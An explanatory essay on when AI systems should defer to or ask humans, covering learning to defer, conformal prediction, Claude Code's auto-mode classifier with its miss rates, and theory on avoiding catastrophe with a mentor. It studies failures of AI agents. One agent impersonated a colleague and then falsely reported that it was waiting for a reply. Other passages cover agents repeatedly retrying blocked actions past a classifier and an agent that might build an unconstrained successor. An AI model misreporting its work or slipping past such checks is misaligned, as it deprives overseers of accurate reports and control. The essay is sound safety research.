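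To fix this, they use a pessimistic estimate, the lowest accuracy that fits the answers checked so far. With little evidence this estimate is low, so the system asks more. As evidence grows, the estimate rises towards the true accuracy. They also increase the penalty for asking as more cases wait in the queue. For example, if a wrong answer has a penalty of 100 and a query has a penalty of 3, the system should ask whenever the model's accuracy is below 97%. If a long queue raises the penalty for a query to 10, the threshold falls to 90%.

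Saketos and colleagues tested the method on mathematics and medical questions and found that accounting for the queue made a large difference when the experts couldn't keep up. But they assume that the experts are always right, which sets h to zero, so the rule would keep asking tired reviewers even after their answers were no longer useful.

### Learning where the person does better

A better rule would estimate h for each case. David Madras and colleagues proposed this in 2018 under the name learning to defer. The system trains on past cases, each with the right answer and the answer a person gave. It learns both to answer and to predict when the person would be right, and it defers if the person's chance of being right is at least as high as its own.

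Unlike Chow's rule, learning to defer takes into account how likely the person is to be right. With a rejection cost of 0.2, Chow's rule hands over any scan on which the system is less than 80% sure. If the system is 70% sure of a scan and radiologists get 60% of such scans right, Chow's rule hands it over even though the radiologist is more likely to be wrong. If the system is 90% sure and radiologists are right 98% of the time, learning to defer passes the scan to a radiologist, while Chow's rule leaves it with the system.

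The aim in training such a system is to minimise mistakes by whoever ends up deciding. Standard training methods can't minimise a count of mistakes directly, because it changes in jumps, so researchers use a smooth substitute. In 2020 Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag showed that the substitute chosen by Madras and colleagues could lead to the wrong rule even with unlimited data, and they supplied one that leads to the right rule. Rajeev Verma and Eric Nalisnick later found that Mozannar and Sontag's substitute gives inaccurate estimates of how likely the person is to be right, which matters if a designer wants to use those estimates in a cost calculation.

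Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, recount this history and object that some versions train the system to do well only on the cases it will decide itself. The system then does worst on the cases it would normally defer, which is a problem when the experts are ill or on holiday and it has to decide those cases too.

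#### When experts have limited time

The basic rule also ignores how much work people can do. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of a fraud analyst who is better than every colleague at every kind of case. Learning to defer would send this analyst every case, even though the analyst should get only the hard cases that others are most likely to get wrong.

Suppose Ana gets 5% of easy cases and 10% of hard ones wrong, while Ben gets 6% and 40% wrong, and each can take half the work. If Ana takes the hard cases and Ben the easy ones, their average error is 8%. If they swap, it is 22.5%. Ana is better at both, so the best split depends on how much better she is at each. Her error rate is 1 percentage point lower than Ben's on easy cases and 30 points lower on hard ones.

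Alves and colleagues built a system that assigns cases this way. One model estimates each analyst's chance of being wrong on each case, and an optimiser then finds the assignment with the lowest cost of errors that keeps everyone within their limit. The limits can change from day to day without retraining. Training needs only one analyst's answer per case, which is about what a real company has on file. In tests on financial fraud alerts with teams of nine analysts, the method reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% compared with the alternatives. The analysts were synthetic because no large public dataset with many people's answers exists.

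#### When the person's accuracy changes

All of these methods treat a person's accuracy as fixed. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) presents FALCON, a system that instead assumes accuracy depends on how many cases it has already sent to the person. The simulated person's accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then falls along an S-shaped curve. In one example, it falls from a peak of 100% towards 70%.

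Each question then makes the person slightly worse at answering every later one, which the simple inequality leaves out. FALCON learns to save the person for the cases where they help most, within lower and upper workload limits that the designer sets. On a set of photographs in 100 categories, it scored 74.0 on a measure that averages accuracy over different ways of dividing the work, compared with 71.0 for the best competing method. It gained 0.9 to 1.5 points on three other image sets, and 4.2 points with a person who tired quickly and in a way the system hadn't trained on.

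These gains are to be expected when the simulated person tires exactly as the method assumes. Zhang and colleagues also used a decline measured in real mammogram readers, whose recall fell from 78% to 66% over 100 films, but they applied it to a simulated person reading images of colon tissue. Real fatigue may not depend on the number of cases, and total workload didn't predict how the New York clinicians responded to reminders. FALCON also treats every case as equally tiring and allows no recovery within a session.

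*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) makes fewer assumptions about the form of the decline. Its system learns how a person's accuracy usually changes over a session, and can also use whether the person's recent answers were right. The researchers trained it on the accuracy curves of three people who had labelled small photographs for an earlier project. When they replayed those people's actual answers, the method beat ordinary learning to defer by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points. The first two gains are statistically significant, but with 200 answers per person the third could be due to chance.

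Most of the benefit came from the learned timing. In the simulated tests, withholding all feedback on whether the person had been right lowered the score by at most 0.36 points. This suggests that a system could rely mostly on learned timing in workplaces where people tire on a regular schedule. It would still need the person's recent answers to detect unexpected fatigue, such as when someone arrives exhausted.

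The system has a person's recent answers only for the cases it deferred to them. If it rates the person as unreliable and stops asking, it gets no new answers that could show they have recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest still sending that person an occasional case to check. They also warn that such a system leaves more decisions to the model as people tire, which reduces oversight at times when the model may also be wrong.

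Learning to defer needs many past cases with known right answers, and few exist for harmful actions by coding agents. Anthropic collected only 52 real examples for one of its main tests. The method also suits some questions better than others. A programmer may be poor at spotting a dangerous command but is the best authority on whether "old branches" meant the ones on their machine. For questions about what the user wants, h can be low even when the system is far better at technical work.

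### Asking when more than one option remains

Robots face the same kind of ambiguity. If someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and the counter has a plastic bowl and a metal one on it, the robot should ask which bowl they mean. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a planner that asks in such cases, using conformal prediction. This statistical method turns a model's unreliable confidence into a set of options with a known chance of containing the right one.

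Before the robot starts work, its designers collect a few hundred example situations and mark the right action in each. A language model proposes four actions for each situation, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a confidence between 0 and 1. For each example, the designers record a score of 1 minus the confidence the model gave the right option, so a high score means the model did badly.

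They then choose the share of failures they will accept, ε. With N examples, they sort the scores from low to high and take the score, q, in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. For 400 examples and an ε of 15%, that is the 341st. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option whose confidence is at least 1 − q. It carries out the option if only one is left and asks a person if there are more.

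Suppose q is 0.8, so the robot keeps options with a confidence of 0.2 or more. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, both stay and the robot asks. If it gives them 0.85 and 0.10, the robot puts the plastic bowl in the microwave without asking.

The set is guaranteed to contain the right option with probability at least 1 − ε, however badly the model judges its own confidence, because a bad model produces a high q, which leads to larger sets and more questions. When Ren and colleagues replaced their language model with GPT-3.5, which tended to favour certain answer letters, the planner still met its 85% target, but it asked for help in 86% of tasks instead of 67%.

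So the guarantee limits failures but sets no limit on the number of questions. The 67% comes from a test in a real office kitchen, where a simpler method with the same planning success asked in 81% of tasks. When a robot arm sorted toy food in another test, KnowNo asked for help at least once in 92% of trials. Ren and colleagues had made many of the instructions ambiguous on purpose, so ordinary work would need fewer questions, but someone who had to keep questions below a small fixed number couldn't rely on this method to do so.

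The guarantee also covers only the average across tasks, so a robot with 85% success could handle every plastic bowl correctly and still put most of the metal ones in the microwave. And the guarantee relies on Ren and colleagues' assumption that the person always picks the right option when it is in the set. If the robot asks in 60% of tasks and people answer one question in ten wrongly, the guaranteed success rate drops from 85% to 79%.

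#### When new cases differ from the old ones

The statistical guarantee requires that new situations and the calibration examples could all have been drawn at random from the same source. *INSIGHT* (2025), which tests methods for deciding when a robot should call for help, notes that the guarantee no longer holds when objects are new or in different places. A kitchen robot calibrated in one office therefore has no guarantee in another.

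Even a change in the model's settings can make the answer sets contain the right answer less often than they should. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) kept the questions and the trained models the same and changed only the temperature, which controls how evenly a model spreads its confidence over the options, and the numerical precision of its calculations, which companies often reduce to save memory. In one test across eight small models, sets that should have contained the right answer 90% of the time did so an average of 90.2% of the time when the settings matched and 63.9% when they differed.

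The size of the effect varied widely between models and datasets, and in some cases the sets became larger than necessary instead. Calibrating separately for every likely combination of settings and using the most cautious result restores the guarantee for those combinations, but it makes the sets larger and so leads to more questions. Companies that update a coding agent every few weeks would have to recalibrate each time, and I expect many would forget.

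Each action an agent takes also changes what it faces next, so its steps aren't independent samples from one distribution. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole tasks, scoring each task by the step where the model had least confidence in the right action. This restores the guarantee for the whole task but makes the robot more cautious at every step.

#### When no option works

KnowNo also assumes that the robot can carry out whatever it chooses. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) extends the method to robots that sometimes can't. The system generates ten possible movements, predicts the outcome of each and describes the outcomes in words. A second model compares the descriptions with the instruction, and conformal prediction determines which options to keep from the ten movements and "none of the above". If a single movement remains, the robot acts. If several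 options remain, it asks what the user meant, and if only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take the controls and correct it.

Overconfident models also made the robot ask too often, because calibration compensated for their overconfidence by producing large sets of possible movements. Yuan and colleagues reduced this problem by having the model first list what the user might have meant. For example, if the user says to put a block in the hole on "my dominant-hand side", the model lists the possibility that the user is left-handed before it evaluates the movements.

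In a task with a cup and two bins, people intervened for 6% of the robot's steps when the robot could ask questions, compared with 10% when a person watched and stepped in at will. In a harder task with a block and a hole, the figures were 5% and 6%. Yuan and colleagues count each question as a single step of intervention. That is fair if answering takes a second, but it leaves out the time a person needs to switch from other work and understand the question.

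### Letting a second model review first

Calibration examples with one right answer are hard to collect for a coding agent because it can do almost anything on a computer. Claude Code's auto mode instead uses a classifier to make the judgement. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, presents the mode as a middle way between approving every step and switching the checks off.

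The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the contents of files and web pages the agent has read, as well as the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking. If this check flags an action, the classifier reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.

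The documentation lists more than 40 kinds of action that auto mode blocks by default, including deploying to production, deleting data in bulk from cloud storage, changing access permissions, sending sensitive data to outside services, and permanently destroying files that existed before the session. Unlike the fixed rules above, these blocks are interpreted by the classifier based on the user's request. For example, a user can clear a block on deleting a branch by naming the exact branch, but not by vaguely asking to tidy up.

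#### What it misses

Anthropic tested the first version on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees and the 52 harmful ones already mentioned. The quick check alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the harmful ones. Adding the second check cut false blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. With only 52 harmful actions, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. On 1,000 artificial cases of data leaving the company, the full system missed 5.7%. Apollo Research, a safety company, later tested the system on cases built to find its weak points, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made improvements.

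If a system asked a person about every action on which the two checks disagree, nearly all the queries would concern sound actions. Suppose that ten of every 10,000 actions are harmful. The first check flags and the second then clears about 8% of the sound actions and about 10% of the harmful ones. A person would get roughly 810 queries, one of them about a harmful action. By the earlier inequality, asking even a perfect reviewer would be worthwhile only if the damage from that one action were more than 810 times the burden of answering one query. A deleted production database easily meets that threshold, but most other mistakes do not, which is a reason to add an "ask" rule for production systems and leave the rest to the classifier.

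In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as having the user's consent. For instance, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. Users could easily have said whether they meant that, but the classifier registered no doubt that would have triggered a question.

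#### When auto mode returns to the person

When an action is blocked, the agent normally keeps working. It receives the reason and looks for a safer way, while the user gets a notification and can approve the action from a list of recent blocks. The software goes back to asking for approval only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, and auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. Users can't change either limit. In unattended runs there is usually nobody to ask, so the action stays blocked and the agent continues.

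This trigger measures how often the agent has run into trouble, not how much harm the next action could do. If the classifier misses a single disastrous command, the user never gets to review it. Repeated attempts also raise the risk. If an agent tried three versions of a harmful action, each with an independent 17% chance of getting through, there would be a 43% chance that at least one got through before a third block brought in the user. The real figure is probably lower, because a classifier that blocks one version will tend to block similar ones, and the agent has instructions not to work around a block.

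#### Results in ordinary use

Anthropic also compared the two modes in real work. Between May and June 2026, it took sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for it. Among the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as severe as damage to a production system, compared with 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions. Manual approval also did worse at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

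These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and the company doesn't report how often its systems flagged sessions in each mode. If they flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto-mode sessions, then 10,000 manual sessions would contain about 6.3 serious cases and 10,000 auto-mode sessions about 7.2, which would reverse the result. If they flagged both modes at the same rate, auto mode would still have fewer serious cases.

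Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work, and their sessions would contain more serious harm whichever mode they used. And if the model that graded the sessions misses some of the same harmful actions as the classifier, the results will make auto mode look safer than it is.

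The comparison is still useful evidence that manual approval doesn't prevent serious harm in practice, but it is weak evidence that auto mode prevents more. Anthropic could find out whether it does by randomly assigning new accounts a starting mode and counting serious harm in all their sessions, flagged or not. It has already missed one good opportunity to find out. It made auto mode the default for individual and team plans in August 2026 and for other customers later, and comparing similar accounts on either side of that change would have avoided much of the selection problem.

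## Can a limited number of queries guarantee safety?

An agent with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing irreparable harm at each decision has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 decisions without causing any. The rules described so far either limit failures per task or weigh the consequences of each decision separately. A small branch of learning theory instead studies how many questions an agent must ask to limit the chance that it ever causes irreparable harm. A limited number is enough under strong assumptions, but provably not without them.

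### Learning from a mentor

Most learning algorithms with proven guarantees rely on trial and error, which is unsuitable for training a surgical robot because a mistake could do irreversible harm. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) studies an agent that can ask a mentor for help instead of experimenting. The mentor is a person or trusted program that shows what it would do in the agent's place.

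The agent runs for T rounds. In round i it receives an input xᵢ, such as an X-ray, and either chooses an action yᵢ or queries the mentor and does what the mentor would do. The payoff μᵢ(xᵢ, yᵢ) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. Catastrophe means any irreparable harm. The chance of avoiding it for the whole run is the product of the payoffs:

μ₁(x₁, y₁) × μ₂(x₂, y₂) × … × μ_T(x_T, y_T)

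The agent never observes these payoffs, because in real life people see whether a disaster happened, not how likely it was. The agent learns only from the mentor's answers.

Regret measures how much worse the agent does than the mentor would have done on the same inputs:

regret = log(mentor's product) − log(agent's product)

If the mentor would have a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe and the agent has a 90% chance, the regret is about 0.095. Plaut and colleagues want the total regret to approach zero as T grows. Ordinary online learning, in which an algorithm learns while it works, only requires the average regret per round to approach zero. A self-driving car could meet that standard and still crash 1,000 times in its first million trips, as long as its crash rate kept falling toward zero.

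The agent also needs some way to apply an answer to a new case. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalisation. If m(x) is the mentor's action for input x, then for any two inputs x and x′

|μᵢ(x, m(x)) − μᵢ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance between x and x′

The left side compares the mentor's action for x with an action copied from x′. For example, if a doctor safely ignores a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, ignoring an otherwise similar 3.1 mm spot is probably safe too. The constant L limits how quickly the risk from copying grows with the distance between the inputs. If L is 1 and the inputs are 0.01 apart, copying lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most one percentage point.

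### Why a few questions are not enough in general

Plaut and colleagues first prove that a mentor and local generalisation do not suffice by themselves. If the expected number of queries, Q, grows more slowly than T, the worst-case regret is at least on the order of

L × √(T / (Q + 1))

which grows without limit. Even if the mentor never causes a catastrophe, the agent's chance of causing one in the worst case approaches 100% as T grows.

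The proof constructs a world with as little pattern as possible. Inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, and there are two actions. The range from 0 to 1 is divided into many equal sections, and a coin toss decides which action is right in each. An answer in one section gives no information about the others. If there are far more sections than queries, the agent has to guess in most of them and is wrong half the time. No single wrong guess is very dangerous, because local generalisation prevents the payoff from changing much within a narrow section, but the risks add up.

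Suppose L is 1 and the agent makes 10,000 queries in a million rounds. The construction uses 100,000 sections, of which at least 90,000 contain no query. The agent guesses wrongly in about 450,000 rounds, and each wrong guess carries an average catastrophe risk of one in 400,000. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is therefore about 32%. With a million queries in a billion rounds, that chance falls to about 2%.

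Few real tasks are this patternless. A programmer who refuses to delete one shared branch will probably refuse to delete the next for the same reason. The theorem is therefore poor evidence that query-based designs fail in practice, but anyone trying to prove such a design safe must assume some regularity in the mentor's decisions.

### When a limited number is enough

The positive result assumes the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a policy matching every possible combination of answers. Policies of the form "remove every spot above a certain size" have a VC dimension of 1, because none of them removes a small spot and leaves a larger one. In the patternless world, the VC dimension equals the number of sections, so it grows with T.

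If the VC dimension is finite, the result also requires that the inputs aren't too concentrated on a few awkward values. That requirement is unnecessary if the Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure of simplicity, is finite. Ordinary online learning needs the same conditions, so Plaut and colleagues have shown that an agent with a mentor and local generalisation can learn the same policies when mistakes are irreparable.

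Their algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight. In each round it picks a policy at random, favouring those with more weight, and considers the action that policy proposes. It queries the mentor in two situations:

- It asks at random, with a fixed probability, and then lowers the weight of policies that disagree with the answer.
- It asks when the input is unfamiliar, meaning that no recorded input for which the mentor chose the proposed action lies within a set distance.

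Otherwise the agent carries out the proposed action. Suppose the policy proposes ignoring a 3.1 mm spot and the set distance is 0.2 mm. The agent goes ahead if the mentor has ignored a 3 mm spot, but asks if the mentor has only ignored spots smaller than 1 mm.

The random questions limit how many wrong actions the agent takes. The distance rule limits how dangerous each one can be. Any wrong action is one the mentor chose for a nearby input, so its extra risk is at most L times the set distance.

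Let n be the input dimension, the number of measurements that describe an input. Ignoring constants and other factors, the bounds in the published ICML paper are

regret: T^(−1/(2n+1)) × log T

queries: T^((4n+1)/(4n+2))

As the number of rounds T grows, total regret and the share of rounds with a query both approach zero. The number of queries is sublinear, meaning it grows more slowly than T, but it can still be large. The table shows the scale of these bounds for a million rounds and the distance within which the algorithm treats an input as familiar.

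| Input dimension (n) | Queries | Familiar distance | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.0001 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 370,000 | 0.02 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 720,000 | 0.27 | 7.2 |

The figures for queries and regret show how the upper bounds scale, not how many to expect, and they leave out factors that can be very large. One such factor is the spread of the inputs raised to the power n. For inputs that fill a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, it can be as large as 100,000. The full bound would then be far above a million queries, so in a run of a million rounds it would not rule out a query in every round.

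The large numbers come partly from the algorithm itself, not only from cautious analysis. With the settings Plaut and colleagues use for these bounds, it asks at random in 10% of rounds when n is 1 and in 72% when n is 10. A person answering 100 queries a day would need 1,000 working days for the one-dimensional case.

The regret figures are also discouraging. A regret of 0.14 leaves the agent with 87% of the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe, while a regret of 7.2 leaves it with less than 0.1% of that chance. In ten dimensions, the regret expression keeps rising until about 1.3 billion rounds and doesn't fall below 0.1 until about 10⁶⁷ rounds. In the same setting, if L is 1, an action that the algorithm treats as familiar could add 27 percentage points of risk.

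The dimension matters so much because the agent needs earlier answers close to whatever comes next. Five well-placed answers put every point on a line of length 1 within 0.1 of an answer. Covering a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 as closely takes at least 3.9 billion answers. A shell command, with the files and servers it affects, surely needs more than ten measurements to describe, so a company can't use these bounds to work out how large a query budget its coding agent needs.

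### When an action changes what comes next

An agent could avoid most catastrophes by doing nothing, but it would then be useless. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to agents that also have to earn rewards, in environments where one action can permanently change what is possible later.

The new paper illustrates the difficulty with two actions, one leading to "Heaven", where rewards are high forever, and the other to "Hell", where they are low forever. An agent without help can't tell which is which, and trying one may trap it in Hell. Some earlier definitions of regret miss this problem because they compare the agent with a good policy only in the situations the agent has reached. An agent in Hell then has no further regret, since every action there is equally bad. The new paper instead starts the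 mentor and the agent in the same place and compares the rewards each collects on its own path. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the agent loses nearly all the reward it could have had.

The proof has three steps. The first takes an algorithm that receives the right answer after every round and modifies it to learn from a random sample of answers instead. The second adds the rule to ask about unfamiliar situations, so that the algorithm avoids catastrophe. The third shows that any algorithm with a general guarantee against catastrophe also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. Roughly, each mistake can shift the agent's future only slightly away from the mentor's, and that shift can reduce the total reward by at most the reward from T rounds. The total lost reward is therefore at most T + 1 times the bound on catastrophe regret (in the version that adds up losses instead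 of taking logarithms). If that regret approaches zero, the average reward lost per round does too.

Queries and lost reward both grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). For a million rounds, again ignoring other factors, each is about 32,000 for n = 1 and 530,000 for n = 10. These query figures are lower than those in the ICML paper, but the bound on catastrophe regret shrinks more slowly, as T^(−1/(2n+2)). With rewards of at most 1 per round, a loss of 530,000 would be more than half of the maximum total reward.

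Plaut and colleagues call these bounds "only barely sublinear" when n is large and say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They expect that starting with existing data would help considerably, since the agent would no longer have to cover the whole space with questions. A coding agent might need far fewer queries than the agent in the theory, which starts with no knowledge, because it has already learned from a vast amount of code, but the proof doesn't cover that case.

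### What counts as familiar?

Both proofs depend on measuring distance in a way that reflects danger. If the risk of cancer jumps at exactly 3 mm, a suitable measure has to place spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm far apart. The agent needs correct distances to earlier inputs, but it doesn't need to know L or how the measure works. Plaut and colleagues show that without local generalisation, no algorithm can guarantee safety with a sublinear number of queries, even if the mentor's policy is simple and the inputs are well spread.

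This is hard in software because a command that deletes a branch on the programmer's own machine can look much like one that deletes it from the shared server. An agent that compared the text of commands might treat permission for the first as a precedent for the second. The agent that followed Windows junctions into live files had a similar problem, because the folders looked ordinary. In such cases the agent doesn't ask because nothing seems unfamiliar.

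The later paper compares this requirement to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has. I think this is the theory's most serious weakness as a guide to practice, because companies can't get a measure of distance that reveals every hidden danger by paying for more of a mentor's time.

### Agents that assume the worst

An older approach does not measure distance. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a Bayesian agent, which considers many possible models of the world and updates the probability it assigns to each. The agent selects the most probable models until their combined probability reaches β, for example 95%. It then chooses the plan with the best worst-case result among those models.

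Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it also has a mentor. At each step, the agent randomly draws one model of the world and one of the mentor, weighted by its beliefs, and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. It lets the mentor decide if this estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by a random margin, or if that value is zero.

To see the safety argument, suppose the agent has never deleted a production database. One model of the world is correct except that it predicts zero reward forever after the first such deletion. Nothing the agent has seen contradicts this model. If β is high enough to include it, deleting the database has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses something else or lets the mentor decide. Nobody has to tell the agent that deletion is bad, or even describe the event.

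The chance that the agent ever causes a given unprecedented event on its own is at most

(1 − β) / w

where w is the agent's initial belief in the gloomy model for that event. If w is one in a million, keeping the chance below 1% requires a β of more than 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its chance of asking approaches zero, but they don't show how soon. The calculations are intractable unless the set of models is very simple.

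*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a simpler agent with stronger results. Its true rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but it believes that a reward of −L is possible, where L is now a large number that the designer chooses. After a long period of good rewards, the agent has little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new, like an employee who is too well paid to risk changing jobs. It hands control to a mentor whenever the value it expects falls to −1 or below. It also hands over control at random times, for several steps in a row, to learn from what the mentor does.

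The expected number of safety handovers has a fixed limit, however long the agent runs. Random handovers take up on the order of T^(2/3) × log T of the first T steps, so their share of steps falls, but only slowly. If the agent values each step's reward 1% less than the previous step's, the formulas imply that a mentor is still in control about 70% of the time around step one million.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is large enough, the agent never causes a given event before a mentor does. The required L doubles with each extra bit in the shortest program that can recognise the event. The limit on safety handovers grows in proportion to L, so protecting against an event whose program is 20 bits longer raises that limit by a factor of about a million.

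No computer can run this agent exactly, though an approximation may be possible. The agent also avoids good surprises along with bad ones, so it can't reach a result that requires an action no mentor would take. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, and that a mentor who took over the original might have no power over the successor.

### The mentor who never tires

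In all these theories, the mentor follows a fixed policy, answers at once and is as good at the last query as at the first. In the formula r × c × t, the theories concern r, the chance that a dangerous decision reaches a person. They set t to 1, because the environment pauses until the mentor answers, and they assume c doesn't depend on how often the agent asks. The theories limit how often a person has to answer, but they don't model automation bias, fatigue or slow reaction.

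The mentor can be imperfect, since regret only compares the agent with the mentor. But a mentor with a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe per decision would have a 63% chance of causing a catastrophe over a million rounds, and an agent that matched that record would not be safe in any ordinary sense. In the ICML paper, Plaut and colleagues say that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that people should perhaps avoid the application if no such mentor exists.

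Automation bias is absent from the theory partly because a mentor chooses an action without seeing the agent's proposal, whereas a reviewer answering a permission prompt judges one. Cohen and Hutter observe that a mentor may fail to recognise a series of actions that leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never take those actions. By that reasoning, a programmer who would never delete the shared branches might still approve a command that deletes them. Asking programmers to write the command themselves would bring practice closer to the theory, but each query would take much longer to answer.

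Fatigue could undo the guarantee. Suppose a mentor is perfect at first, but each answer adds one in a billion to the chance that the next answer causes a catastrophe. After 100,000 queries, the one-dimensional figure for a million rounds, the risk per answer is one in 10,000. But the risks summed over all the answers come to about 5, so the chance of avoiding catastrophe is less than 1%. With 32,000 queries, the chance would be about 61%.

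In this example, the total risk from the mentor's answers grows with the square of the number of queries, so no algorithm whose queries keep increasing with T could make that risk approach zero. If the mentor recovers fully after every 100 answers, the total risk still grows, but only in proportion to the number of queries, and it is about 0.5% for 100,000 queries. How quickly people recover may therefore matter as much as how many questions they get.

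Wrong answers can also do harm later, because the algorithm in the ICML paper records the mentor's answer to an unfamiliar input and treats the same action as safe for similar inputs. If a tired mentor allows one dangerous action, the agent may repeat it many times without asking. The random questions would sometimes expose the mistake, but the proof assumes that all the answers follow one policy in the known class. A mentor who answers differently when tired breaks that assumption.

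Regret would need a new definition as well. If the standard is a mentor who handles all million rounds and gets steadily worse, the agent could match that mentor and still be dangerous. A rested mentor would be a more useful standard, but an agent that can only consult a tired one may be unable to meet it.

The fatigue-aware versions of learning to defer don't provide such a guarantee. The model of Zhang and colleagues is closer to the problem here because the questions themselves tire the person, whereas in the theory of Mou and colleagues, the person's accuracy changes over time whether or not the system asks questions. But both methods are designed to maximize the share of correct decisions, and neither paper proves a limit on the chance of catastrophe.

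Safety also depends on which errors become more common. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy scans they correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. The resulting false alarms waste time and worry patients, but they are less dangerous than missed cancers. A system that tracked only overall accuracy might stop asking these radiologists, even if they were still catching as many cancers as before. A guarantee for a mentor who tires would have to count dangerous answers separately and account for how each query affects later answers.

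## Do current AI agents ask when they should?

Asking fewer questions reduces a reviewer's workload, but it keeps people safe only if the agent asks about the right decisions. A coding agent lacks the measure of distance that the mathematical theory assumes. The agent usually has to notice for itself that something is wrong or missing, so it asks only about problems it suspects.

### Uncertain or confidently wrong

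Suppose a programmer tells two agents to clean up old branches, meaning only those on the programmer's own machine. One agent isn't sure whether this includes the shared server, so it asks. The other is 98% sure that it does and deletes the shared branches without asking. So r, the chance that a harmful action reaches a person for review, is zero for this mistake. Having the agent ask when it has less doubt doesn't help much, because an agent that asks even when it is 98% sure will ask about nearly everything.

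*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically for agents that pass difficult work to a stronger model. The method's success depends on calibration, which means that when an agent gives itself a 90% chance of success, it should succeed about 90% of the time.

Agents that are confidently wrong often have evidence of their mistake. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a project. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. In 72% of the 95 failed runs they studied, the log contained evidence against the agent's mistaken belief before the run failed. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. A language model annotated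 the runs. The sample contains only failures, so the figures don't show how often agents make such mistakes.

Tests of the finished code may not expose the error either. In *sudo L7* (2026), which tests whether coding agents have the judgement of senior engineers, Claude Opus 5.5 built a system for splitting donations and passed 267 tests, but the product already had that feature. The agent should have pointed this out and asked what the user needed.

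### HiL-Bench

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) measures whether agents notice missing information. Trained annotators created three to five gaps in each of 150 software tasks and 150 database tasks from existing benchmarks. Of these gaps, 42% are missing necessary details, as when a question asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Another 36% are ambiguous requests, and 22% are contradictory instructions.

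An agent can't find the missing details in the files or reasonably guess them. Elfeki and colleagues kept a task only if models almost never solved it without help and at least one model usually solved it when given all the missing details. Most gaps become visible only after the agent starts work. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 63% of the gaps with normal access to the database and 11% from the task description alone.

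Agents could ask questions through a tool called ask_human(), which used another language model in place of a human. The model compared each question with the list of gaps. If the question targeted a gap, the tool returned the stored answer. Otherwise, it returned "irrelevant question". Each question could fill only one gap.

The benchmark scores the questions with a measure called Ask-F1:

precision = useful questions ÷ all questions asked

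recall = gaps found ÷ all gaps

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose an agent asks four questions, three of them useful, and finds three of six gaps. Its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.5 and its Ask-F1 is 0.6. An agent that asks 50 questions to find four of five gaps has a recall of 0.8 but a precision of 0.08, so it scores about 0.15. Agents therefore score low if they ask too little or too much. The score does not account for stakes, so a missed question about a label's colour counts as much as one about deleting a database.

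The table gives the results in per cent. A model solved a task if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Tasks | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Database | 87 | 5 | 15 | 25 | 19 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Database | 86 | 17 | 23 | 38 | 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Database | 89 | 34 | 60 | 47 | 53 |
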